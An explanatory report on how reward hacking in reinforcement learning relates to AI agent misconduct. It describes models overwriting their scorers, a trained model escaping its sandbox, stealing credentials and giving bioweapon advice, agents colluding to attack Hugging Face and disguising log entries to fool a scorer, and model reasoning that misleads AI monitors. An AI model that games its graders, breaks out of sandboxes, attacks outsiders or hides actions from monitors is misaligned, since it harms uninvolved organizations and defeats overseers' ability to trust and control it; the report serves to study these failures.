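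Greater ability can make a model cheat less or more. GPT-5 used the shortcut only four times, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano used it 368 times, mostly on the harder puzzles. A model that can find the rule has less reason to list the trains. But a model also needs some skill to exploit a verifier. In one of the replications by Arunkumar and colleagues, a better starting model raised the harm done by the sufficiency verifier from 0.017 to 0.087. As models improve, they may cheat less on tasks they learn to do honestly but find new exploits on tasks that remain too hard.

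In these experiments, the harm required a gap between the verifier and what people intended, and optimization determined how much of that gap the model exploited. This is encouraging for tasks where people can write an exact verifier and keep it out of the model's reach. If the model can change the verifier, even an exact one gives no protection. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

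An exact verifier checks only the result. Lean accepts a valid proof whether the model found it by reasoning or by taking over other people's computers to run a larger search. The models in most of these experiments could only write an answer, so the experiments can't show whether optimization would make a more capable system ignore harms that its verifier doesn't measure.

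## Reports on the behaviour of frontier agents

AI agents can run programs, use the internet and work for days without supervision, so a flawed reward can lead them to harm people who have nothing to do with the task. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' computers during tests. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to cheat, to find out whether cheating on tasks leads to a wider disregard for people and limits.

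### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

Wang and colleagues describe how a model that exploits one weak test might learn a general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator will reward, and carry that habit over to new tasks. In some cases the model may then adapt to the evaluator, for example by faking good behaviour.

In late 2025, Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat during production-style reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that their misbehaviour spread beyond the training tasks. One model planned, in its private reasoning, to lie to a user about its goals. The models misbehaved most in other ways when their training instructions warned against cheating, and least when the instructions encouraged it.

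This makes sense if models learn from what an action means as well as from its reward. A model rewarded for cheating that its instructions forbid learns that breaking rules earns reward, but if the instructions allow the cheating, the model is still following them. Anthropic says it uses permissive instructions in real training in case it fails to catch some cheating. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave this kind of misalignment hidden until certain contexts trigger it, so a model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

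Anthropic followed up with a larger experiment in August 2026. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments where they knew cheating was possible. They think the experiment plausibly resembles a real training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat, as expected. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside organizations to get an answer key, even after describing the organizations' systems as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

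Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal anything wrong with it. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and notes that training versions of several frontier models reason about graders without special prompting.

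Hacker-Opus is strong evidence that cheating in training can lead to disregard for outsiders, because the researchers could compare the model before and after. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of RL, which would require training another copy for just as long on tasks without loopholes. Hacker-Opus is a variant of the production model Claude Opus 4.8, which is a rough substitute for that copy. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that Hacker-Opus carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did. Production models go through RL too, so the loopholes seem to matter more than RL itself, as in the controlled verifier experiments. But production models are also trained to behave well, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies come from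 Anthropic, so the second is not an independent replication.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system meant for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal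 prototype not intended for release.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check a record of their work and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

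The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this judge worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and METR's investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

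Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack.

This was worse than exploiting a loophole in a test, because the agents looked for clues in the private systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. Yet they didn't act as if they were maximizing only their own scores. Some ruined their chances on their own tasks to run experiments whose results only other agents could use. One of them still had a very large budget, but reasoned that its own prospects were probably near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which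 might explain this behaviour. The agents' cooperation made the attack more dangerous, because each stolen credential soon reached hundreds of them.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions. METR found disguised commands in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. When the agents explained why, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

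### Reckless but not secretive

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

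The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

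Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but when researchers reran that moment, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times.

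Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task in these four cases. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The incidents fit a wider pattern. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, but case studies can't establish how often this happens. So the agents' disregard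 for outsiders is well documented, but the lasting pursuit of power that Byrnes expects from RL by default is not.

### What RL rewarded

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. If RL in general taught models to argue their way around rules, they should do it more as training continues. But in Mythos 5's training, the share of attempts with a mild form of it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end. In Anthropic's simulated tests, which score biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Opus 5's average improved from about 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 late.

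The tasks that developers choose for RL can make a large difference to how a model behaves. Anthropic has created tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks. For a second version, it left them out and also penalized unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing these tasks a mistake.

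In a later experiment, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through RL, with an average score of about 5.2, and continued its training with a wider set of such tasks. Its average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Another AI model assigned the scores, based on only 60 simulated runs per version, but Anthropic considers the difference significant. So RL can strengthen restraint as well as weaken it, which supports the suggestion, made in reply to Byrnes, that developers should continue character training alongside everything else. The benefits may also extend to failures nobody has targeted, since biased reasoning had become less common in newer models before Anthropic tracked it closely. However, Anthropic's testing before release didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and it had never included an exercise like the ones that went wrong.

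### Fewer escapes in newer models

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, but this greater ability did not make it more reckless. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

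Despite the low figure, recent models do sometimes reach outside their sandboxes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and put something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced reaching outside by up to 96%, so unclear limits may cause much of it.

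Anthropic also built simulations based on the incidents. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise, and the share in which it tried to escape its sandbox during other programming work:

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
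| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models mostly attempted fewer escapes, but they did not consistently take fewer severely harmful actions. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on this measure but no better than Opus 4.6. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

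These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of ability. Anthropic removed exploitable tasks from training and added training in restraint while its models became more capable, so the improvement may show that developers can currently reduce the problem faster than it grows. Other faults can get worse at the same time. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

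Newer models are also more likely to suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this suspicion from a model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

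Suspecting that a scenario is a test could make a model behave worse or better. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when it had written that something about the situation was fake, so suspicion can make a model more reckless. A model that thinks researchers are judging its conduct may instead be more careful. Suppose a model suspects such a test in 90% of scenarios and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 31% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 3.1%, but its rate in real use would be 31% if it never suspected a test there.

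### The missing comparison

To learn how much RL contributed to the incidents, researchers would need an equally capable agent trained without it, and none exists. A base model left alone with an ExploitGym task would probably do no harm, but perhaps only because it couldn't work for days or break into anything. Researchers could get around this by making the harmful actions easy, as Anthropic did in its simulation of the Hugging Face attack to measure willingness instead of skill. The same design could compare a model before and after ordinary RL.

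Outsiders can't easily trace the causes either. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. METR's investigators couldn't run that model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed everything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and trace the most serious ones to the conditions of training and use.

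The known incidents are also not a random sample. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied those that had used the message board, so the 90% participation rate doesn't describe a typical agent. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million found no others as severe. This is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a simpler scan.

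A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI monitor that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.
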